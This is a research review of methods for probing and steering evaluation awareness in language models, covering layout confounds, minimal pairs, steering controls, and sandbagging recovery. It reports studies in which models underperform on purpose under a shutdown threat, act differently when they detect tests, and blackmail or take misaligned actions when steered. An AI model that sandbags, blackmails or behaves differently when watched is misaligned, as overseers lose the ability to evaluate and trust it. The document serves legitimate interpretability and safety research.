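Matching within categories also works for properties that are hard to measure precisely. Kazei restricted a probe for correct answers to 153 questions about obscure facts, so that it could no longer succeed by separating well-known facts from recent events. The probe slightly outperformed the best text-based baseline on the full set but trailed it by 2.5 percentage points on this subset, a difference that is also within the variation between test folds.

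Kirin matched more strictly, comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question so that question difficulty was identical for both. On 73 held-out pairs, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time, with a 95% interval of 64% to 83%. Token confidence and the question features did so 52% of the time. The probe's scores therefore reflected more than difficulty, even though the gain across questions was inconclusive.

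The matched answers still differed in their text and position in the response. A TF-IDF classifier that used the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, about as well as the probe. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the correct answer came later in the response than the incorrect one in 185 pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs.

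## When a probe passes the length check and still reads layout

A baseline rules out only the property it measures. Suppose a researcher collects 100 multiple-choice test questions and 100 user requests, with the same lengths in both groups. Prompt length then has an AUROC of 0.5, while the number of option letters has an AUROC of 1. A probe that responds only to those letters also has an AUROC of 1, so it beats the length baseline even though it detects only layout.

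A baseline that counts option letters would expose a probe that relies on them, but another probe might respond to line breaks or to stock phrases such as "which of the following". Each baseline covers one property, which the researcher has to think of first. A more general test changes the layout while keeping the intended property fixed, which covers every layout feature at once.

### Separating layout from context

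*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, by Viliana Devbunova, applies this test to probes for evaluation awareness. The study combines two contexts with two layouts, giving four groups of prompts.

| Layout | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

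To create the rewritten requests, Devbunova assigned each user request to the benchmark it suited best and dropped those that suited none. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the rest, for example as questions with four options.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew the same number of user requests from each bin. This left 1,076 prompts in each of these two groups, which length can't separate except through small differences within a bin. The rewritten requests are slightly longer and the dialogue lines shorter.

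The probes are logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and user requests, the usual contrast, in which layout and context vary together, and a second probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Label | Standard probe | Four-group probe |
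|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Dialogue lines | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten user requests | Ordinary use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe follows the layout almost perfectly. It classifies 96.7% of benchmark-style prompts as tests and none of the free-form ones, averaged over the two contexts. Averaged over the two layouts, it classifies 49.4% of test prompts and 47.3% of ordinary prompts as tests, so context changes the rate by only about two percentage points. The pattern is the same at every layer with published results, from layer 8 to layer 31.

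Held-out prompts from the two original groups could not have revealed that the probe reads layout. Suppose a group's average score is αC + βF, where C is +1 for a test and −1 for ordinary use, and F is +1 for benchmark layout and −1 for free-form text. In the original groups C always equals F, so the score is (α + β)C, and any α and β with the same sum fit the data equally well. In the two added groups F equals −C, so the score is (α − β)C. The researcher can then solve for α and β from their sum and difference.

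The percentages depend on the probe's threshold, but changing the threshold wouldn't help. Since 94.5% of the rewritten requests score above it and all the dialogue lines score below it, the probe scores the rewritten request as more test-like in at least 94.5% of pairs. With context as the label, its AUROC on these two groups is at most 0.055.

Two further checks support layout as the explanation. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user requests in a formal, impersonal style but kept them free-form, the standard probe still classed almost none of them as tests. Devbunova also found that DeepSeek-V3 had mistakenly filled in an answer in some of the rewritten questions. Removing these answers raised the share classed as tests from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the leaked answers had been hiding part of the effect.

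### Two debatable labels

The label of the rewritten requests is debatable. A person who saw a four-option question without any context would reasonably take it for a test item, even if its topic came from a user's request, so a perfect detector of test-like prompts might flag these prompts too. The label of the dialogue lines is also debatable, because little in them indicates a test. Each is only the opening line of an exercise, without the rest of the dialogue or the question about it, and Devbunova describes the group as an approximation. The standard probe's 0% on these lines may therefore be more sensible than the other probe's 100%.

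One result doesn't depend on these labels. The standard probe classifies user requests as ordinary use, but it classifies nearly all of them as tests once they have the layout of a benchmark question, so it responds to layout. Devbunova concludes that probes trained this way fail to isolate a separate representation of context, but doesn't conclude that the model lacks one.

Models' own judgements may also depend on layout. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested these judgements on the same four groups. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on chat transcripts but 0.491 on the four groups, and the best of 32 model runs reached only 0.622. Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model classified over 90% of the benchmark questions correctly but almost none of the rewritten requests.

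If a model takes anything that looks like a benchmark question for a test, a probe that follows layout may also follow the model's judgement. The four-group design separates layout from the prompt's origin, but not from what the model infers from the layout. However, probes and stated judgements can diverge. Nayan and colleagues found that their probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' stated judgements below chance.

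### Whether the result applies to the original probe

Devbunova did not rerun the probe that Nguyen and colleagues built, and the two probes differ in important ways. Devbunova's standard probe was trained on data in which layout and label coincide, whereas the original training pairs hardly differ in layout. The original probe also averages over all tokens, while Devbunova's uses only the last one, which in a multiple-choice prompt usually belongs to the final option.

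The original model also has 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six smaller models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models with about 12 billion or more, they made up about 60%, and another 35% or so came from remembering a benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose. If this trend continues, layout should matter less in a 70-billion-parameter model. But the evidence is the models' stated reasons, as categorised by another model, and Singh and Chaudhary warn that these may not reflect the actual computation.

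Layout could still affect the original probe through its test prompts. When Noël trained a word-based classifier on these 400 prompts, the words that best indicated a test included "choice" and "choices", while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use.

In the original study, the probe that Nguyen and colleagues built from true-or-false questions about ordinary facts reached an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.816 for the chosen probe, a gap of about one standard error of either score. This is a concern because there is no obvious reason for a truth direction to separate benchmark items from user requests unless it also responds to some other difference between them. The system prompt about testing could have contributed if the researchers used it for these questions too.

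Scoring the original direction on the four groups would settle much of this. It would require no new training, only running the model on the dataset's 5,733 prompts. If the direction scored user requests the same before and after rewriting, the layout objection would not apply to it.

### Whether training on four groups repairs the probe

Devbunova concludes that the four-group probe learned the context, because layout no longer predicts the label in its training data. But the source of the prompts still predicts the label. Every ordinary-use prompt comes from ShareGPT, including the rewritten ones, and no test prompt does. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts under instructions to preserve each request's intent and information, so topics typical of ShareGPT remain. A probe could reach the same percentages by learning those topics.

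A linear probe might also learn each group separately. If the activations encoded only context and layout, each along its own direction, the four group averages would form a parallelogram, and no linear probe could separate one diagonal pair (benchmark questions and user requests) from the other (dialogue lines and rewritten requests). If the groups also differ in other ways, their averages will generally not lie in one plane, and a linear probe can learn any grouping of them. A useful control would be to train a probe on this diagonal grouping, which corresponds to no concept. High accuracy would mean that a probe can succeed on context even if the activations don't represent context.

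The test data can't distinguish these explanations, because Devbunova held out a random 20% of the same groups. On prompts from new sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, the four-group probe classed none of 920 as tests. The model may represent these prompts as real requests from malicious users, in which case the probe could be reading the model correctly. But whatever let the probe identify every dialogue line did not carry over to other free-form prompts that researchers use in tests.

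The dataset a prompt comes from can have a large effect on probe results in Llama-3.1-8B. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on this model to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset was represented in both training and testing. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on it, the AUROC across all the held-out prompts fell to 0.912. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. A separate linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same layer's activations 89.1% of the time.

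The four-group experiment would need more sources to use the same test. A researcher could leave out one of its three benchmarks, such as GSM8K, but the experiment has only one source of user requests and one of free-form test prompts, so leaving out either would empty a group. Adding requests from WildChat would solve this problem for ordinary use.

Removing source information from the activations is a poor substitute. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, performance on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that separate attacks from harmless prompts.

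If the source of a problem completely determines its label, regressing the source out of the activations can't give an informative result. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes that classify problems as deductive, inductive or abductive (inferring the best explanation), with each type drawn from a single benchmark. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100% accuracy. After the researchers regressed source, number of answer options and response length out of the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, essentially chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation. But source and type are the same variable in these data, so removing source also removes type, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the type of reasoning perfectly.

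### Filtering out revealing text

Another approach is to remove the text that reveals the label and test the probe on what remains. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies this to probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out the revealing text, which included system prompts and the models' written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

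The paper also tests models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it, so there is no such text to remove. For bias, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 on these models. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to chance. Some of the drop may be due to the training itself.

Deleting the revealing words and running the model again removes their influence. If a researcher instead leaves the words in the prompt and only excludes their tokens from the pooled score, a probe that keeps its score may still depend on those words, because attention has already passed information from them to later tokens.

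Deleting words can also introduce new differences between the classes. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes still separated the classes well but ranked them in reverse, possibly because the deletions left the malicious prompts with fewer alarming words than the harmless ones. The result is strong evidence that the probes depended on vocabulary, but it can't show whether the activations also contained information about intent.

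The same paper therefore adds pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary, without altering either text. Standard probes also performed poorly on these pairs. In a small pilot study, training on such pairs substantially improved the results.

### One concept, many directions

Even when the task text is identical in both classes, the researcher has to choose the wording that presents a prompt as a test. Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. He placed the same tasks inside each framing and computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the 36 pairings of an evaluation framing with an ordinary-use one.

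The directions depended heavily on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.37. 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all of them, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 31.5% was specific to the ordinary-use framing.

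These shares account for the average cosine. For any one direction, 5 of the other 35 use the same evaluation framing, 5 use the same ordinary-use framing, and 25 share neither. If the components are at right angles to one another, the expected cosines for these three groups are 0.67, 0.59 and 0.27, with a weighted average of 0.375. Two research teams that each wrote their own framings would therefore get directions with a cosine of about 0.27, an angle of about 74°.

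The choice of framing can reverse a study's conclusion. Noël correlated the probe's score with model size in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When he kept the evaluation framing fixed and used three different ordinary-use framings, the correlations were 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Four models are very few, but each framing's trend was similar when he recomputed it on separate halves of the test prompts. Across all 36 combinations of framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

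The text-only baselines can't reveal this problem, because length has the same AUROC on the test prompts whichever of the 36 directions the researcher uses. Adding tasks doesn't help either, since a single task already gives almost the same direction as the full set. Averaging the directions from six framings of each kind does help. It reduces the framing-specific variance to a sixth, which raises the common share from 27% to about 70%, though the common part may still reflect words that all the evaluation framings use. Noël estimates that comparing models requires about nine framings, even on favourable assumptions.

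### Contrastive directions tested within one dataset

In most studies of evaluation awareness, the label is the dataset a prompt came from. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, instead labelled each prompt individually. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a test, and to avoid discussing tests in its reasoning. This makes it a model organism, a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. A probe then has to predict from earlier activations whether § will appear. Because both outcomes occur within the same dataset, the probe can't succeed by recognising the source.

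Four of the ten probes were contrastive directions from pairs of statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and its counterpart about an AI evaluator. The researchers computed these directions on the original model and applied them to the trained one. When applied just before the model began reasoning, the four probes had median AUROCs over four datasets of 0.45 to 0.56. All four scored below 0.5 on WildChat.

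One of these directions, built from 16 pairs, reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. But every BBH prompt in the study begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. At the start of the reasoning, the same direction scored only 0.427. On the other three datasets, it scored between 0.44 and 0.50 before the reasoning began. Heidari and colleagues built their direction with the same method, and it exceeded 0.7 at separating an honesty benchmark from WildChat. They used different models, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that differences between datasets can account for part of such a score.

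The failure has other possible explanations. Training may have changed how the model represents evaluation, so that directions from the original model no longer fit. The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench prompts, so the trained model seems to recognise tests mainly by their question format. Directions from explicit statements about evaluators may detect that a prompt mentions an evaluation rather than that the model has recognised one. A probe trained on the original model's reasoning about tests did better on WildChat, at 0.794, but stayed near chance on two other datasets.

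### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in only one respect. A surface property that both prompts share can't help a classifier rank them, even if the researcher never thought to measure it. Minimal pairs are therefore more general than a set of baselines, but each pair tests only the difference it contains.

A thorough test uses two kinds of prompt pair. The first kind changes the layout but keeps the intended property, as when Devbunova rewrote user requests as benchmark questions. The probe's score should barely change. The second kind keeps the layout and changes the property, as when Wang and colleagues replaced "bomb" with "bread" in a harmful request. Here the score should change a great deal. Both kinds are needed because a probe that gives every prompt the same score passes the first test, and one that responds to any change passes the second.

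Matched pairs often differ in more than the researcher intends. In the training pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, one prompt in each pair contains wording that suggests an evaluation, such as a reference to a benchmark. A classifier that looks for such words could separate the pairs without access to the model, so a probe that separates them may be detecting the wording rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

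Swapping roles removes this difference in vocabulary. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a test of whether a model represents the option it did not choose. The rejected path leads to two states, one that continues towards a reward and one that is a dead end. In the paired version, the two states exchange roles, while the available labels and the chosen action stay the same. A probe that always picks the same state is right in one version of each pair. If the researcher counts a pair as correct only when both answers are right, this probe scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%.

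Swapping roles still leaves word order as a cue. A probe can pick up that cue even from an untrained network, as it did with the sentences about Lisa and Jane, so a probe on role-swapped prompts also needs an untrained network as a baseline.

Probes can also do well when surface cues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether probes on Llama 3.1 8B can predict three separate labels describing the capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes got all three labels right 60.5% of the time. Classifiers based on word counts, word sequences and another model's sentence embeddings scored 36% to 39%. The probes must have used information that these baselines missed, although a more powerful text classifier might also have found it.

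## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a probe reads the intended property, the model's later layers may not use it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Information that the model ignores

In the introspection study by Rubin and colleagues, a probe on the partly trained model identified the altered sentence almost every time, while the model answered at chance. The activations contained the answer, but the model didn't use it in its reply.

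A model may sometimes represent that it is being evaluated without making much use of that information. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. But evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

A model can represent the same information in two places and use only one of them. In a toy model with two coordinates, both are +1 for test prompts and −1 for ordinary ones, but the later layers read only the second. A probe on the first coordinate has an AUROC of 1, yet changing that coordinate never changes the output. A researcher who changed only the first coordinate would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the difference between test and ordinary prompts.

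### Steering and the equal-size control

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model generates text:

x′ = x + αv,

where v is the direction and α is the strength. If v points from ordinary use towards tests and the later layers use that direction, a positive α should make the model behave more as it does in tests.

The length of a random control direction doesn't affect its AUROC, but it does matter in steering. Adding a small vector αv to the activation changes an output score, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, by about α(g·v), where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. Doubling the length of v therefore doubles the change. A large push in almost any direction can also disrupt the model, so a steering experiment needs a random vector of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens, as a control in addition to the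 unsteered model. This control shows how much of the effect could come from any push of that size.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five Gaussian vectors for this purpose, scaling each to the length of the steering vector and subtracting its effect from the steering vector's. With the original answer format, the average standardised effect was between 4.84 and 5.06, whichever random vector was the control. With the reversed format, it was about zero. A direction can therefore have a clearly larger effect than random vectors in one format and no average effect in another.

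A random control can also be unintentionally too small. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. When two random directions defined the plane, five of six models showed little or no effect. But a rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane. For a random plane in a model with 4,096 coordinates, that part is typically about 2% as long as the activation. A plane built around a meaningful direction probably contains more of the activation, so the random rotation probably also changed the activations less.

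### Steering against sandbagging

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their probe direction could undo sandbagging on 1,000 WMDP questions. With ordinary instructions, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 58.6% correctly. They then told it that it was in an evaluation of dangerous knowledge, that too much competence would get it shut down, and that it should get as many questions wrong as possible. Accuracy fell to 15.6%. They measured each intervention by its recovery, the share of the lost 43 points that it restored.

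They steered with the probe directions and with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i,

where b is a fixed offset and most of the weights f_i are zero. Each direction d_i is a feature, and researchers label it according to the texts that activate it. Nguyen and colleagues chose five features related to sandbagging, deception or testing, five related to expertise, truthfulness or following instructions, and five unrelated ones as controls. They tried each at four strengths.

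They also tried telling the model, in a short note added to the prompt, that it was now deployed, was not in an evaluation and did not need to worry about being shut down. The table converts the recovery figures to accuracy.

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.6% |
| Probe direction | Under 5% | Under 17.8% |
| Unrelated "kaomoji" feature | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Best feature | 25% | 26.4% |
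| Note in the prompt | 83% | 51.3% |

WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy, which counts as 22% recovery. A sandbagging model scores below that because it avoids answers it recognises as correct, so any disturbance that makes its choices random will raise its accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which means that even the best feature's result is consistent with guessing, although the note's result is not.

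Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that steering with features may only have added "more targeted noise". Checking which questions the steered model answers correctly could help settle this. These should mainly be questions it normally gets right if steering restored its knowledge, but should be spread evenly across all the questions if steering made it guess.

### Why an unrelated feature is not a neutral control

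The kaomoji feature, which responds to Japanese emoticons and cutesy text, recovered almost as much accuracy as the best feature. The relevant features, those related to sandbagging, deception, testing or answering multiple-choice questions, still did better overall and accounted for 12 of the 14 highest recoveries. But a feature's label describes the text that activates it and may be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Kaomoji often consist of symbols in parentheses, and the prompt required answers such as "(A)", so this feature may have interfered with the answer format. The paper reports no steering with random vectors of the same size, which would have shown how often an arbitrary vector has such an effect.

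Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a better-controlled experiment that used 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model to misbehave. Without steering, the model said it was being tested in over 80% of them and never took a misaligned action. Steering against directions related to evaluation reduced these statements and raised the rate of misaligned actions to at most 8–9%. Steering against ten random sparse-autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen features reduced the statements less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the strength of the steering alone doesn't cause the misbehaviour. Anthropic also steered with vectors built from contrasting pairs of statements, but their lengths varied, so the random features are not a same-length control for them.

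A replication on GLM-5, an open model, found that unrelated directions can have large effects. According to Smith's AI-generated news report, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation did. Steering towards "bottom" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top" led the model to say it was being tested and not to blackmail anyone.

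A stricter control would therefore use many vectors built from unrelated contrasts and scaled to the same length. An isotropic random vector is a weaker control, because pushes that follow the activations' covariance disrupted GPT-2 more than isotropic ones did. Another control keeps the method of construction but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The result can still contain part of the original direction, and *SteerCheck* measures how much. With 16 pairs, the original direction typically remains at about a quarter of its strength before the vector is rescaled.

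### Predicting and changing what models say

Heidari and colleagues tested whether their probe predicts what models say about being tested and whether steering changes what they say. Six models each answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rated each output from 0 (no sign of awareness of being tested) to 3 (an answer adapted to the test). At least 93.9% of every model's outputs scored 0.

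The probe's correlation with these ratings exceeded the random-direction baseline in only two of the six models, and only slightly. Mutual information, which also detects relationships that don't steadily rise or fall, was within about 0.006 nats of the baseline in all six. Reading the activation at the end of the output instead of the end of the prompt made little difference.

The correlations are low partly because models rarely mention tests. If a share p of the outputs has a nonzero rating, and we treat all nonzero ratings as equal, the rank correlation is

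ρ = √(12p(1 − p)) · (AUROC − 0.5).

For Qwen3-32B, p is 5.27%, so even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of 0.39. The probe's observed peak of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74, or 0.26 if it ranks the outputs backwards. The best random direction, the baseline, has a correlation of 0.134, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67 or 0.33. Both are therefore more informative than they appear from their correlations.

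Steering had a clearer effect. The researchers tested four of the models, adding vectors up to the length of the average activation. Pushing towards evaluation raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, from baselines below 0.1. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and sometimes returned empty answers.

A direction can change the ratings without predicting them well, because steering moves activations much further along it than they naturally vary between prompts. Suppose activations have an average length of 100, and scores along the direction have a standard deviation of 2 across the MASK prompts. A full-strength push then moves the score by 100, or 50 standard deviations. An effect too small to notice between ordinary prompts could become large.

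Heidari and colleagues used random directions as controls for classification, correlation and mutual information, but not for steering, where they compared the steered outputs only with unsteered ones. Pushing the same distance in the opposite direction provides a partial control, because disruption caused only by the size of the push should be similar either way. The opposite push raised the ratings less, so the direction probably matters. However, the bookshelf vector also had different effects when added and when subtracted, so this asymmetry doesn't show that the direction is specific to evaluation.

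A higher rating also doesn't show that the model has recognised a test. The direction comes from prompts that mention an AI evaluator, so adding it may just make words about evaluation more likely. The ratings depend on the scale too. On a looser scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave nonzero ratings to 57–67% of the unsteered outputs from the post-trained Olmo models, compared with 3–6% on the original scale. The researchers rated the steered outputs only on the original scale.

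### A direction that steers but does not predict

Donnelly and colleagues found a larger gap between steering and prediction in their model organism, which marks its answers with § when it recognises a test. Just before the model began reasoning, the direction that Hua and colleagues had built from 16 prompt pairs predicted the symbol no better than chance (median AUROC 0.485). Yet it was the most effective steering direction Donnelly's team found that didn't reduce performance.

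They added it at six layers, scaled each time to about 10% of the activation's length. The share of HarmBench answers containing the symbol rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. A slightly stronger push towards deployment lowered the share to 0.2%. Hua and colleagues had earlier tested steering on a model trained to write Python type hints (which state what kind of value a variable holds) only during evaluations. Steering the model towards deployment reduced this behaviour.

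Statements in the system prompt had a stronger effect than steering. Telling the model organism that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. On MMLU, it normally used the symbol in 99.7% of answers. Steering towards deployment lowered the share only to 90.6%, while telling the model organism that it was not being evaluated lowered the share to 0.1%.

Steering can show that a direction affects the model's output, but the model may not use that direction in ordinary operation. Anthropic therefore checked whether the evaluation features predicted behaviour without steering, using 1,000 outputs from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among outputs that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. The features may play some part in the model's natural behaviour, but they explain little of its variation.

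### What a null steering result shows

A direction that fails to steer can still be an accurate probe. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering vectors for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well it steered.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their probe direction recovered little accuracy because Llama doesn't use this representation to sandbag on WMDP. This is plausible, since the prompt told the model to answer wrongly, and it could do so without judging for itself whether it was in a test. The note did change the model's behaviour, but it contradicted both the claim about an evaluation and the threat of shutdown, so its success doesn't show which mattered.

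The push may also have been too weak. The researchers scaled the probe direction to length 1 and used strengths of up to 1, but they don't report the length of the activation vectors. If a typical coordinate is 0.1, an activation with 8,192 coordinates has a length of about 9, and the strongest push is about 11% of that. If a typical coordinate is 0.5, the strongest push is about 2% of the activation's length. Even a strong push at one layer could fail if the model also holds the information elsewhere, as in the toy model.

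A model may still use a representation on other tasks when one task gives a null result. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering test awareness significantly changed safety behaviour in reasoning models, and that the effects differed between models.

The null result could be more informative with a further experiment. The probe direction came from yes-or-no questions about being tested, so the researchers could steer along it while asking the model new questions of that kind. If steering changed those answers at strengths that left WMDP accuracy the same, it would be strong enough to affect the output, and the null result would be good evidence that sandbagging doesn't depend on this direction. If those answers didn't change either, the null result would be weak evidence about how the model sandbags.
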